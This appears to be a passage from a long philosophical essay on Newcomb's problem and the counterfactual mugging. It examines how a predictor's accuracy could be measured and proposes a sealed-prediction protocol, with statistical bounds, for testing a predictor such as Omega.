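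Nozick's rule that the box stays empty for anyone who randomises would prevent the difficulty. Neal thinks the rule is unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes a different rule: if the Predictor expects you to one-box with probability p, it fills the box with probability p. Your expected payoff is then $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when you are certain to one-box. But if you choose by tossing a fair coin, this Predictor is right only half the time, even though it knows your plan exactly.

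Something similar can happen without a coin. If the Predictor reads only your first inclination, and you know that inclination, you already have the information that your final choice would otherwise have given you.

### Prediction by category

Neal describes a scheme that he thinks could be carried out today. The Predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as where they were born, how tall they are, whether they have taken a philosophy course and how large their brains are. These facts only have to correlate with people's choices, not cause them, and it would be a coincidence if they did not correlate, given how many other habits differ between groups. For example, the forum post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that philosophical training is associated with a shift towards two-boxing.

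In his worked example there are two categories. Scaled to 1,000 people, they look like this.

| | Larger category | Smaller category | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Two-boxers | 760 | 90 | 850 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

If the Predictor always predicts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3 per cent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4 per cent). To make the two percentages equal, it must also predict one-boxing for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger category. It then correctly predicts 77.0 per cent of one-boxers and 77.0 per cent of two-boxers.

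The Predictor first has to find out how often people in each category one-box. It can't just ask them, because people often answer hypothetical questions differently from how they behave when the money is real. Neal's solution is for the Predictor to deceive a first group of people. It tells them that they face a Predictor of accuracy R, supports the claim with faked evidence (bribed witnesses, for example), and watches what they do. It then checks whether those choices would have allowed it to reach accuracy R. If not, it tries a lower figure on a new group, and repeats this until the accuracy it claims matches the accuracy it can achieve. From then on it can make genuine predictions, and later players can rely on its record of them.

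Neal concedes that the process might never settle on a useful figure. People told that the Predictor's accuracy is 0.7 might behave in a way that allows an accuracy of only 0.65, people told 0.65 might allow only 0.6, and so on down to one half. He thinks this is unlikely, because players who trust the Predictor less may two-box more often but need not become harder to predict.

The nearest thing to a trial of the scheme is a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which Neal discusses. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had been predicting their choices from their earlier answers in the session. They also said that 92 per cent of those who took only the second box had found the large prize in it, against 17 per cent of those who took both. Of the participants, 65 per cent one-boxed. The program did not exist, but the prizes were worth about a dollar,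 so the participants had little reason to question the record. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people. Even so, the figures suggest that an honest Predictor of modest accuracy is possible.

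### How much the player may know about the method

None of this shows that the record applies to you. In the two-category example, if you know the rule and know that you are in the smaller category, you can be sure that the box is full. If you know that you are in the larger category, you know that the box has a 13.9 per cent chance of being full, whatever you do. In either case your choice gives you no further information about the box, so the 77 per cent figure is useless to you.

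If you don't know your category, condition (k) holds exactly, and your choice is evidence about which category you are in. Of the 150 one-boxers, 110 are in the smaller category, so after one-boxing you should think it 73.3 per cent likely that you are in that category, where the box is certainly full. The other 26.7 per cent is the chance that you are in the larger category, where 13.9 per cent of the boxes are full. Your overall chance of a full box is therefore 77.0 per cent. The same reasoning for two-boxing gives a 77.0 per cent chance that the box is empty. It is plausible that you don't know your category if it depends on gene variants or brain volume, but much less so if it depends on age or height.

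Condition (k) can also hold if you know your category but have no idea how its members tend to choose. Neal considers cases where R is 0.7 and there are two categories. If the categories are the same size and you have the same expectations about both, the chance that the Predictor is right about you is exactly 0.7. If one category contains 80 per cent of the population, and you start by treating every rate of one-boxing as equally likely, the chance is about 0.72 for a member of the larger category and 0.63 for a member of the smaller.

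Stronger opinions about the categories can make the record a worse guide to your own case. In his most extreme case, you start out expecting both categories to lean towards two-boxing, one more than the other, and you belong to the smaller category. The Predictor then has a 77 per cent chance of being right about you if you one-box and only a 29 per cent chance if you two-box. This clearly breaches condition (k), but EDT still recommends one-boxing, because the box is 77 per cent likely to be full if you one-box and 71 per cent likely if you two-box. The average payoffs are $769,000 for one-boxing and about $714,000 for two-boxing. So the condition is stricter than the argument for one-boxing requires. The argument fails when you know something that makes your choice almost useless as evidence about the prediction, as with the philosophy student and the randomisers.

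Neal regards private knowledge as the biggest threat to condition (k). You might have grown up in a fringe religion that you think has shaped your reasoning, or you might come up with an ingenious argument for two-boxing that you doubt anyone else in your category has thought of. In his calculations, if 80 per cent of people have some private trait and you lack it, the chance that the Predictor is right about you can fall from 0.70 to 0.56. The Predictor can reduce the problem by keeping its categories secret or by making them narrow, so that a trait that is unusual in the population is common in your category. Neal says that whether this would work is an empirical question, and that his argument needs only a scenario that is easy to imagine.

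He meets the condition mostly by keeping the player ignorant. The 77 per cent figure applies to you because you cannot tell how you differ from the other players. If you learned more about yourself, it could stop applying, even if the Predictor and its record stayed the same.

Another of his examples shows that a record can remove the conflict between EDT and CDT. In what he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the Predictor makes the same prediction for everybody, filling every box if most people in the population one-box and none if most two-box. You know only that the majority is 80 per cent, and you initially think it equally likely to favour either choice. If you regard yourself as typical, one-boxing should make you 80 per cent confident that most people one-box and that your box is full. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing and CDT two-boxing. But if you see the result of a single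 earlier game before you choose, you know whether your own box is full, because it has the same contents as that player's. You should then take both boxes on either theory.

### Prediction by simulation

Finer categories should raise the accuracy, but Neal doubts they could raise it to something like 99.99 per cent. Some people's choices will depend on whether a particular memory happens to surface, or whether a pencil breaks mid-calculation. To foresee such things, the Predictor would need detailed measurements of the person's brain. Brains differ so much at that level of detail that statistics about earlier players would be little help. He concludes that the Predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts and the room they are in.

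Aaronson reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. You could base your choice on anything about yourself. In his example, a player recalls a summer camp, a counsellor and a hidden candy bar, counts the letters in their names, and takes one box because the number is odd. A Predictor that can foresee this choice can foresee anything else about you, so Aaronson calls the task "you-complete" and counts the Predictor's model as a copy of you.

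Commenters on his post doubt that the Predictor needs so much. One points out that it only has to predict one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. He adds that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the Predictor could check whether a player had heard of it and accepted it. This seems a good objection to inferring a simulation from a high score. You could choose by counting letters, but hardly anyone will. If fewer than one player in 10,000 is that erratic, and the rest are easy to predict, a Predictor could reach 99.99 per cent without simulating anybody. Neal's argument therefore depends on how many players are erratic, which you can't learn from a record of correct predictions.

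Where the Predictor does simulate you, Neal thinks that CDT changes its advice. He assumes functionalism, the view that anything which works in the right way has a mind, whatever it is made of. A detailed simulation of you is then conscious, and while you deliberate you cannot tell whether you are the person or the simulation. If you are the person, one-boxing costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, one-boxing causes the Predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With even odds, the expected gain from one-boxing is

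½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

CDT recommends one-boxing as long as the chance that you are the simulation is greater than 1 in 1,001. But the simulation must care about what happens to the real player, since it will never spend the money itself. Neal finds it bizarre to suppose that it wouldn't. If it doesn't care, you should choose as though you were the real player, and CDT recommends two-boxing again.

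He is less confident that such a simulation is possible. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state, and nobody knows whether a coarser copy would reliably make the same choice. A program on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy exactly, but he treats that as a different problem from the one about human choosers.

According to the forum post *Omega lies*, a Predictor that works by simulation cannot be as honest as the stories describe. In Newcomb's problem, it tells the simulated player that it has already made its decision, which is not yet true. In the counterfactual mugging, when the coin has landed heads, it tells the simulated player that the coin landed tails.

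Commenters offer several replies. Omega might predict you without simulating you, just as people can predict that a novice will lose to a chess grandmaster without working out the moves. If all humans one-boxed, Omega would need to know only that you are human. It could also word its statement more carefully, such as "either I am simulating you to find out your response, or this is reality and I have already predicted it". Another commenter argues that Omega isn't lying, because it is talking about the simulated coin, which did land tails.

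The careful wording keeps Omega honest but changes the problem. CDT recommends one-boxing only if you suspect that the boxes have not been filled yet. A player who fully believes the traditional announcement thinks they have been filled, so CDT recommends taking both. Neal acknowledges a version of this point. He requires players to be sure of the set-up, and he accepts that one could say a player who might be a simulation is not sure of it. There would then be no valid Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect Predictor. One commenter on *Omega lies* raises the more general worry that CDT would need some way of recognising copies of the decision-maker. It is unclear why a simulation should count as a copy if an ordinary prediction does not.

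### Should equal scores count equally?

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a Predictor that bases its predictions on nationality. Neal describes a similar case in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the Predictor is right 80 per cent of the time and the players do not know how it makes its predictions. It might use church membership lists, library loans, bowling scores or restaurant orders.

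Suppose the town sends 500 Italians and 500 Norwegians to play, and 80 per cent of the Italians one-box but only 20 per cent of the Norwegians do. One Predictor looks up only each player's nationality. A second interviews each player and, within each nationality, correctly predicts 80 per cent of the one-boxers and 80 per cent of the two-boxers.

| | "One box" predictions, by nationality | "One box" predictions, by interview |
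|---|---|---|
| 400 Italians who one-box | 400 | 320 |
| 100 Italians who two-box | 100 | 20 |
| 100 Norwegians who one-box | 0 | 80 |
| 400 Norwegians who two-box | 0 | 80 |
| Accuracy for one-boxers | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy for two-boxers | 80% | 80% |

The two Predictors have the same score, both overall and for each act. But an Italian who knows that the first Predictor predicts from nationality, and that Italians tend to one-box, knows that the box is full. Under EDT, that player should take both boxes. Against the second Predictor, the same player should expect $800,000 from one-boxing and $201,000 from two-boxing. So under EDT, a player should treat Predictors with equal scores alike only when the player knows nothing that distinguishes their methods.

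A sufficiently detailed record would show the difference. Among Italians, the first Predictor forecasts "one box" as often for two-boxers as for one-boxers, so it can't tell them apart. Before relying on an accuracy figure, a player should therefore ask for the results among people who match everything the player knows about themselves. But these groups soon become very small. Four yes-or-no facts divide the players into 16 categories, so 100 games leave about six in each. Six correct predictions out of six are compatible with an error rate of up to 39 per cent, and separating one-boxers from two-boxers would make the groups even smaller.

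CDT treats these two Predictors alike, since neither makes the contents of the box depend on what you do now, but it treats a simulator with the same accuracy differently. Suppose a Predictor simulates players almost perfectly, but a careless assistant fills the wrong boxes 20 per cent of the time. Neal mentions such an assistant as one way a good simulation could have a lower accuracy. If you are the simulation, one-boxing raises the chance of a million from 20 to 80 per cent, which is worth $600,000. At even odds of being the simulation, the expected gain from one-boxing is $299,500. CDT therefore recommends one box here and two boxes against the Predictor that goes by nationality, although both are right 80 per cent of the time.

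## Why does ordinary play never test the predictor in a counterfactual mugging?

In Newcomb's problem, the Predictor's record is hard to apply to yourself. It is easy to compile, though, because after each game anyone can look in the opaque box and compare the prediction with the player's choice. In the counterfactual mugging, Omega can play any number of rounds without anyone being able to make that comparison.

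### What an onlooker sees

Suppose Omega plays one round with each of many people, and an onlooker sees every toss, request and payment. On tails, the onlooker sees whether the player hands over the $100 but never learns what Omega predicted. On heads, whether Omega pays reveals its prediction, but the player makes no choice.

| Round | Player's choice | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | seen | seen, from the contents of the opaque box |
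| Counterfactual mugging, tails | seen | not shown |
| Counterfactual mugging, heads | none made | seen, from the payment |

No round of the mugging lets an onlooker compare a prediction with the act it was about. There are four possible combinations of player and prediction, and the onlooker can't tell all four apart, whichever way the coin lands.

| If asked, the player would | Omega expects the player to | Seen on tails | Seen on heads |
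|---|---|---|---|
| pay | pay | player pays | player gets $10,000 |
| pay | refuse | player pays | player gets nothing |
| refuse | pay | player refuses | player gets $10,000 |
| refuse | refuse | player refuses | player gets nothing |

Every result in the last two columns appears twice, once where Omega is right and once where it is wrong. For example, a player who gets $10,000 on heads may be someone who would have refused to pay on tails. In Newcomb's problem, the four combinations lead to four different payoffs, so you can tell from a player's winnings whether the Predictor was right.

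The players see even less than the onlooker. If the coin lands heads and Omega predicts that you would have refused to pay on tails, it gives you nothing, and you may never learn that there was a game.

### The same gap in causal inference

Statisticians have a similar problem when they study causes. In the framework Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s, each patient in a drug trial has two potential outcomes: how they would fare with the drug and how they would fare without it. The drug's effect on that patient is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both, because the patient either takes the drug or doesn't. In 1986 Paul Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

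Omega's coin works like the random assignment in such a trial. If it lands tails, we learn the player's answer, and if it lands heads, we learn what Omega predicted about that player, but we never learn both from the same toss.

Holland described two ways around the problem, and each has a counterpart here. One is to estimate only the average effect. If 60 per cent of treated patients recover and 50 per cent of untreated patients do, the drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points. This works because the average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two averages. But it does not show how many patients the drug helped. The drug could have helped 10 per cent and harmed nobody, or helped 50 per cent and harmed 40 per cent. Omega's accuracy is like the number of patients helped, because it depends on the combination of two facts about each person.

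The other way is to assume that the person stays the same and try both conditions in turn. Suppose Omega plays 20 rounds with one woman, who pays on all 11 tails and gets $10,000 on all 9 heads. If she would also have paid in the heads rounds had the coin landed tails, Omega predicted her correctly each time. This does test Omega, but in a different game, because Nesov's offer comes only once and a player who expects more rounds can hope that paying now will earn $10,000 later. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* discuss a repeated version, in which a traveller might meet a beggar or a god on any given day, and several find it much easier to justify paying there. Omega might predict such people perfectly and still be unable to predict who would pay if no more rounds were coming.

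The missing information is easier to get here than in the medical case. Nobody can find out how a treated patient would have done without the drug, but Omega could easily make a prediction about a player who then gets tails. The onlooker lacks that prediction only because Omega doesn't reveal it.

### How much can many rounds reveal?

Let *a* now stand for the share of players who would pay if Omega asked them, and *b* for the share Omega expects to pay. A fair coin divides the players at random, so the onlooker can estimate *a* from the tails rounds and *b* from the heads rounds. After 1,000 rounds, about 500 of each, an estimate near 60 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points, which shrinks with more rounds.

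The onlooker wants to know Omega's counterfactual accuracy, which is how often its predictions match what people would have done in a situation that did not arise. Here, that is the share of heads players about whom Omega is right. Because the coin toss makes these players a random sample of all players, this share should be close to *m*, the share of all players whose disposition matches Omega's prediction.

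Suppose that 60 of 100 players would pay, and that Omega expects 60 to pay. If these are the same 60 people, Omega is right about everyone. At worst, the 60 it expects to pay include all 40 players who would refuse, plus 20 who would pay. Omega is then right about those 20 and wrong about the other 80. Its accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent.

The general case works in the same way. Let *x* be the share of players who would pay and whom Omega expects to pay. The four groups then have these shares:

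would pay, expected to pay: x

would pay, expected to refuse: a − x

would refuse, expected to pay: b − x

would refuse, expected to refuse: 1 − a − b + x.

Omega is right about the first group and the last, so

m = x + (1 − a − b + x) = 1 − a − b + 2x.

None of the four shares can be negative. This means that *x* can't exceed *a* or *b*, and can't be less than 0 or less than a + b − 1. Putting the largest and smallest possible values of *x* into the formula for *m* gives

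|a + b − 1| ≤ m ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

| Pay when asked (a) | Rewarded on heads (b) | Possible match (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% to 100% |
| 60% | 90% | 50% to 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 0% to 10% |

Ordinary play can therefore refute a claim of high accuracy. If 60 per cent of players pay but Omega rewards 90 per cent, it must be wrong about at least 30 per cent of them. But equal rates prove very little. If both rates are 60 per cent, Omega could be right about every player or about only 20 per cent of them. If it is right about every player, payers can expect $4,950 more than refusers before the toss, which is Nesov's result. If it is right about only 20 per cent, then on heads it rewards every refuser but only a third of the payers, so payers can expect $3,383 less than refusers.

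In the 90–90 case, Omega must be right about at least 80 of every 100 players. At that minimum, it rewards all 10 refusers and leaves out 10 of the 90 payers, so refusers do better than payers. As with the Predictor that always says "two boxes", high overall accuracy can simply reflect how common one answer is.

No pair of rates can rule out that Omega ignores the players altogether. If it picks whom to reward at random, at rate *b*, its expected match is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which always falls within the bounds. When both rates are 60 per cent, the expected match is 52 per cent.

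The onlooker can narrow the range by sorting players into groups. Suppose that students make up 60 per cent of the players, that 95 per cent of them pay when asked, and that Omega rewards 95 per cent of them on heads. Among everyone else, both figures are 7.5 per cent. Both overall rates are still 60 per cent, but the match must be between 90 and 100 per cent for students and between 85 and 100 per cent for the others, or between 88 and 100 per cent overall. So Omega must be doing more than picking at random from the whole population. But it might know only whether each player is a student, because picking at random within each group would give a match of about 89 per cent.

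### Three Predictors that look the same when they ask for $100

Suppose again that 60 per cent of people pay when asked. Among players whose coin lands heads, an accurate Predictor rewards exactly those who would have paid, while a random Predictor rewards 60 per cent regardless of whether they would have paid. A fraudulent Predictor never rewards anybody and tells every player that the coin came up tails.

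If one of these Predictors has just asked you for $100, you can't tell which. Each tells you that the coin came up tails and that you might have had $10,000, and nothing further happens whether you pay or not. Comparing notes with other people who got the same request doesn't help, because 60 per cent of them will have paid whichever Predictor asked. An onlooker who sees the heads rounds can identify the fraudulent Predictor, but can't tell the accurate one from the random one, because both produce the same rates.

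To expose the fraud, people need to see the coin and the payments for themselves. If 20 people sign up before their tosses, an accurate Predictor should pay each of them with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the chance that it pays none of them is less than 1 in 1,000. They have to sign up beforehand so that the Predictor can't approach only the people it wants to ask for money. A single verified payment proves that the Predictor sometimes pays, but not that the recipient would have handed over $100.

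To expose the random Predictor, we need a prediction and an answer from the same person. One way to get both is to have the Predictor write down each prediction before the toss, then check the predictions about people who get tails. The random Predictor would be right about 52 per cent of the time, so its chance of being right ten times in a row is about 0.14 per cent. The same check would catch a supposedly accurate Predictor that makes mistakes. Comparing groups is a weaker check. If students pay far more often than other people but Omega rewards both groups equally often, Omega can't be predicting well. But if the reward rate matches the payment rate within each group, Omega may only be sorting people by occupation.

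### What can the stipulation of honesty do?

*Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates that Omega is honest and "can compute the counterfactual truth". This excludes the random and fraudulent Predictors, because such an Omega doesn't hand out rewards at random or invent the toss or the offer.

Besides Omega's honesty, the $4,950 calculation needs a stipulation about which rounds Omega chooses to play. One commenter suggests that Omega may know in advance how the coin will land, as long as the odds are even given what you know. Another replies that Omega's decision to make the bet must then not depend on what it knows about the coin. Otherwise, Omega could play only when it foresees tails. It could truthfully say that it had tossed a coin and would have paid you on heads, yet never pay anyone.

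If Omega predicts by simulation, the simulated player has to trust it too. *Omega lies* points out that the arguments for paying hold only because the simulated player believes the false report of tails. A simulated player who doubted the report might answer differently. Omega wanted to know how you respond to a report you trust, but it would then learn how you respond to one you doubt.

Several commenters on Nesov's post object to being told to trust Omega. One asks how you would check that it is not "a drunk in a bar", and thinks the offer sounds like a fraud. You would be right to send away anyone who really approached you like this, but the problem assumes that Omega is genuine. Another commenter accepts that the problem assumes certainty, but sees no way for a person to reach it. A later reply defends the assumption by saying, "When to believe what claims is a completely separate issue".

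It is reasonable to stipulate that Omega is honest and accurate so that people can argue about the rest. EDT and UDT disagree about what to do even when nobody doubts Omega, and better evidence about Omega wouldn't settle that disagreement. The stipulation can be useful even if it isn't exactly true. If Omega would reward 95 per cent of payers and 5 per cent of refusers, payers could still expect $4,450 more than refusers before the toss. But each theory's conclusion about whether to pay is still conditional on Omega being honest and accurate. A person deciding what to do with a real $100 also needs to know how likely that is, and a stipulation doesn't help with this.

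Some commenters try to replace the stipulation with experience. One suggests assuming that you have played a billion rounds of Newcomb's problem with Omega. Another replies that people take only about ten million breaths a year, so remembering that many games would be strong evidence that you are a simulation. Even a shorter history would only be evidence about claims you can check by opening a box, unlike Omega's claim in the counterfactual mugging. A dishonest Omega has a reason to behave well in games you can check and cheat in the others.

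Another proposal is to imagine a world where everyone knows Omega and has long seen it keep promises like this one. That would rule out the fraudulent Predictor, since people would have seen the payments. It would not rule out the random Predictor, which would have the same reputation, because nobody could see whether Omega keeps its promise to pay only those who would have given it $100.

One commenter doesn't assume certainty and instead calculates how much trust would justify committing to pay before the toss. The commitment gains $5,000 on average and costs $50 on average, so it is worthwhile if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that Omega is both right and trustworthy. The $50 figure assumes that a fraud asks for money only half the time. If the fraud always reports tails, each meeting costs $100 and the threshold is about 2 per cent. The commenter also notices that an impostor can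 promise any sum. A promise of $1,000,000 would lower the threshold to about 0.02 per cent without giving you any more reason to believe him.

The blog post *against newcomb* (2025) objects much more strongly to stipulated problems. It argues that Newcomb's problem never happens and that anyone who thinks they are in it should think again, and it quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's view that such a situation "simply cannot occur". The doubt about the mugging does not depend on this claim. Even if an honest and accurate Omega existed and played the game every day, the people it asked for $100 could not learn from the game that it was accurate.

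A commenter on Nesov's post planned to try the game on his friends. He thought the main problem would be convincing them that he was a reliable predictor, and he expected 59 per cent of them to pay. When someone later asked how much he had lost, he admitted he had never got around to it. He could have written down a forecast for each friend before tossing the coin, then compared the forecasts with what the friends who got tails did.

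## Can the claim be tested if the prediction is fixed before the coin toss?

Suppose that the Predictor writes down each forecast before the toss, as the commenter could have done with his friends. Three claims that an onlooker can check can then replace Nesov's premise that Omega knows what you would have done:

1. Before the toss, the Predictor recorded whether the player would pay if asked.
2. When the coin landed tails, the record matched the player's choice in a stated share of rounds.
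3. When the coin landed heads, the player received $10,000 if the record was "will pay" and nothing if it was "will refuse".

None of these claims is about what anyone would have done in a situation that did not arise. We have to infer the further claim that the Predictor was right about the heads players.

Several people have suggested parts of this restatement, usually for other reasons. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* supposes that Omega emulates his decision before it tosses the coin. He argues that he may be the emulation and should therefore pay, but he does not ask how anyone could check the result. An unsigned web explainer, also titled *Counterfactual Mugging*, swaps heads and tails and has the predictor announce that it made its prediction before the flip. Someone also asked the commenter with the friends whether his payments followed his predictions, that is, whether, when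 the coin came up that way, he had given money to those he expected to pay him. None of these writers proposes sealing the prediction and comparing it with the player's choice.

### A protocol

The test needs a witness whom everybody trusts. It could run as follows.

1. The witness chooses the players and gives the Predictor their names. The players do not yet hear about the game.
2. The Predictor studies each player by any means it likes, writes "will pay" or "will refuse", seals the record and hands it over.
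3. The witness tosses a coin for each player.
4. If it lands tails, an assistant who has not seen the record explains the game, asks for $100 and notes the answer.
5. When all the tails players have answered, the witness opens the heads players' records and pays $10,000 for each "will pay".
6. The witness then opens the remaining records and publishes everything.

The witness picks the players so that the Predictor can't select people who are easy to predict. Because nobody has to sign up, the test also keeps Nesov's condition that you first hear of the game after the coin has landed tails.

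The Predictor must not be able to influence or foresee the coin toss. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* suggests using the 1,098,374,928th digit of pi, with odd and even in place of heads and tails. This is fair between two people who agree not to work out the digit in advance, but it would be a poor choice for this test because the Predictor could secretly work out the digit before writing its record.

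The forum writer MBlume, in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), replaces the toss with a red or blue marble that is already in an urn. A commenter there argues that the marble is as random as a toss as long as you don't know its colour. The player's calculation only requires that the player not know the colour, but for the test, the Predictor must not know it either. The test would also work with uneven odds, though if tails came up in only one round in five, there would be fewer answers to score.

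Some readers of Nesov's post wonder why Omega asks for the $100 when it already knows the answer, and one concludes that being asked is evidence that you are a simulation. In the sealed version, the request has an ordinary purpose, because the witness needs the answer to score the record.

### Why the record must stay closed

If players learn the prediction before they choose, their choice may depend on it. Two commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* argue about a worker whose attendance is 99.99 per cent predictable. One says he would be much less likely to go to work after hearing this, since he might stay at home just to be awkward. The other replies that he would keep the prediction to himself, or announce that he has a $50 bet on the worker's attendance and will split the winnings with him if he turns up. Disclosure makes the prediction less likely to come true in the first case and more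 likely in the second, so neither result shows how well the forecaster knew the worker.

No disclosed prediction can be correct for a player who refuses on seeing "will pay" and pays on seeing "will refuse", even if the Predictor understands the player completely. The commenter who made the $50 offer notes that the same difficulty would arise in Newcomb's problem if Omega revealed its prediction before the player chose.

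The assistant should not know the record either. It might ask more warmly if it knew the record was "will pay", or give up sooner if it knew the record was "will refuse", and the score would then partly measure the assistant's persuasiveness. The Predictor must not be able to get the record back, since it could then wait for the answer and write that down as its prediction.

### From tails to heads

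The tails rounds give us records with answers, and the heads rounds give us records without answers. Let D be what a player would do if asked, F the Predictor's forecast, and C the result of the toss. If C is independent of D and F taken together, then

P(F = D | heads) = P(F = D | tails).

The left-hand side is the Predictor's counterfactual accuracy on heads, and the right-hand side is a rate the witness can estimate by counting. It is as if an inspector had drawn half the envelopes at random and checked them. If nearly all of those are right, we should expect nearly all of the others to be.

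We can use the records to partly check whether the predictions are independent of the coin. If they are, "will pay" should be about equally common in heads and tails rounds. Suppose that a Predictor foresees the coin and doesn't want to pay out $10,000. It predicts carefully when tails is coming and writes "will refuse" when heads is coming. All three of the observable claims are true, because it recorded every prediction before the toss, it has a perfect score on tails, and every payment follows the record. But if 60 per cent of players would pay, "will pay" appears on 60 per cent of the tails records and on none of the heads records, which reveals that the predictions depend on the coin.

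A Predictor could still pass this check by cheating in a different way. It might predict carefully only when it foresees tails, and write "will pay" for a random 60 per cent of players when it foresees heads. The two shares would agree, but it would be right about only 52 per cent of heads players. The coin would be independent of the forecasts and of what the players would do, but not of whether the forecasts were right. So equal shares cannot prove that the inference is sound, and the main safeguard is still a coin that the Predictor can't foresee.

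### An example with 200 rounds

Suppose the witness plays 200 rounds, 100 coins land tails, and the Predictor is right in 97 of those 100. If the players are a random sample from a larger population, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the Predictor's accuracy runs from about 91.5 to 99 per cent.

We can also draw a conclusion about these 200 people alone, assuming only that the coin was random. Three of the tails records were wrong, and we don't know how many of the heads records were. If 14 or more of the 200 records had been wrong, three or fewer of them would have fallen in the tails group less than 2.5 per cent of the time. We can therefore reasonably conclude that at most 13 were wrong. That leaves at most 10 mistakes among the heads players, so at least 90 of those 100 records were right.

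The score of 97 can hide very different results for payers and refusers. The table shows three ways to get this score, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Tails rounds | 60 payers, 40 refusers | 90 payers, 10 refusers | 97 payers, 3 refusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers with a "will pay" record | 58 | 90 | 97 |
| Refusers with a "will refuse" record | 39 | 7 | 0 |
| Accuracy for payers | 97% (89–99%) | 100% (96–100%) | 100% (96–100%) |
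| Accuracy for refusers | 98% (87–100%) | 70% (40–89%) | 0% (0–56%) |

In the last column, the Predictor has written "will pay" for everybody. It rewards every player on heads, so payers have no advantage over refusers on heads and lose $100 on tails. In the middle column, the Predictor seems to recognise some refusers, but ten people are too few to show what share it recognises. The witness would need about 800 rounds to score 40 refusers from the same population.

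The check that "will pay" records are equally common in both groups is also fairly weak at this sample size. The first column has 59 such records, 58 for payers and one for a refuser. The heads group could easily have 50 or 70 by chance, since only a gap of more than about 14 percentage points would be suspicious.

A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* gives another reason to look at refusers separately. The commenter distinguishes a Predictor that makes random errors about everybody from one whose accuracy depends on how the player decides. Against the second kind, you might try to decide in a way that leads it to err in your favour. He is discussing Newcomb's problem, where only a two-boxer can profit from a mistake. In the mugging, only a refuser can profit from one, by keeping the $100 on tails and collecting $10,000 on heads because the Predictor mistook them for a payer. The Predictor's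 accuracy for refusers shows how often it makes this mistake.

A Predictor that knows nothing about the individual players could still do well if its forecasts were probabilities and the witness checked only whether they came true at the stated rate. In a population where 60 per cent pay, it could write "60 per cent likely to pay" for everyone and be right in that sense. In *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, Dekel and Feinberg (2005) consider forecasts that assign probabilities to a whole sequence of events. They prove that there is a test that never fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and that an uninformed forecaster cannot manipulate. The witness doesn't need such a test in the counterfactual mugging, because each record is a plain yes or no. A Predictor that can't tell the players apart will write "will pay" about as often for refusers as for payers, which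 the witness can see by comparing the two groups' records.

### What the result leaves out

The test supports an accuracy rate for a group of players. Even if at least 90 of the 100 heads records are right, nobody can tell which ones, so the test cannot establish what a particular player would have done.

In *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals*, Schwarz describes a time traveller who has seen today's results and reports that every fair coin tossed today will land tails. His report covers only tosses that take place, so if you decide not to toss your coin, you can't infer from it how the coin would have landed. Likewise, the tails rounds show only what people did when they were asked to pay. One can argue that the result extends to heads players because a person, unlike a fair coin, presumably has some tendency to pay or refuse before anyone asks, and the toss determined at random whose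 tendency we observed.

The inference also assumes that heads players, if asked, would have been as willing to agree to the request as tails players were. The toss makes the two groups alike on average, but they could come to differ afterwards. Someone who hears that a neighbour has just won $10,000 may take the offer more seriously, so the witness delays the payments until everybody has answered. The assistant must also treat every tails player as they would have treated the heads players.

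Heads players may not answer accurately if they are simply asked afterwards what they would have done. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* thinks that people respond differently to a situation they are in than to one they only imagine, so they cannot reliably predict their own choice unless they can picture the real situation in enough detail. Heads players who know the rules also have a $10,000 incentive to say they would have paid.

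A test at full stakes is expensive. With 60 payers among the tails players, the witness collects $6,000 and should expect to hand out about $590,000, so a tester will be tempted to play for less. The commenter who planned to try the game on his friends thought some would pay because they enjoy silliness and the sums would be trivial, and he was not sure the outcome would be relevant to Nesov's problem. His doubt was justified, because a game in which players pay $1 or receive $100 tests how well the Predictor identifies people who will pay $1, and they may not be the same people who would pay $100.

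Publishing the result may change how later players behave. The first 200 players had no record of the Predictor's accuracy, but later players will know that it scored 97 out of 100. More of them may pay, and they may be easier or harder to predict. The witness may then have to test new groups, as Neal's Predictor does in Newcomb's problem.

### Playing repeatedly with one person

Repeated play gives an error rate for one person instead of a group. Suppose the Predictor seals a record before each of 40 rounds with the same woman, and the coin lands tails in 20 of them. If the predictions for those 20 rounds are all correct and errors are independent, her answers alone rule out an error rate above about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A test in which each person plays only once cannot give a limit like this for an individual.

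The drawback, as before, is that she may pay in the hope of later rewards. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* writes that if Omega approached him after tails and he had never considered the matter before, he would pay only if he thought there was more than a 2 per cent chance of another such offer. The threshold is this low because paying costs $100 and being a payer is worth $4,950 in the next round. By this reasoning, even a faint suspicion that the game will continue could lead someone to pay who would otherwise refuse.

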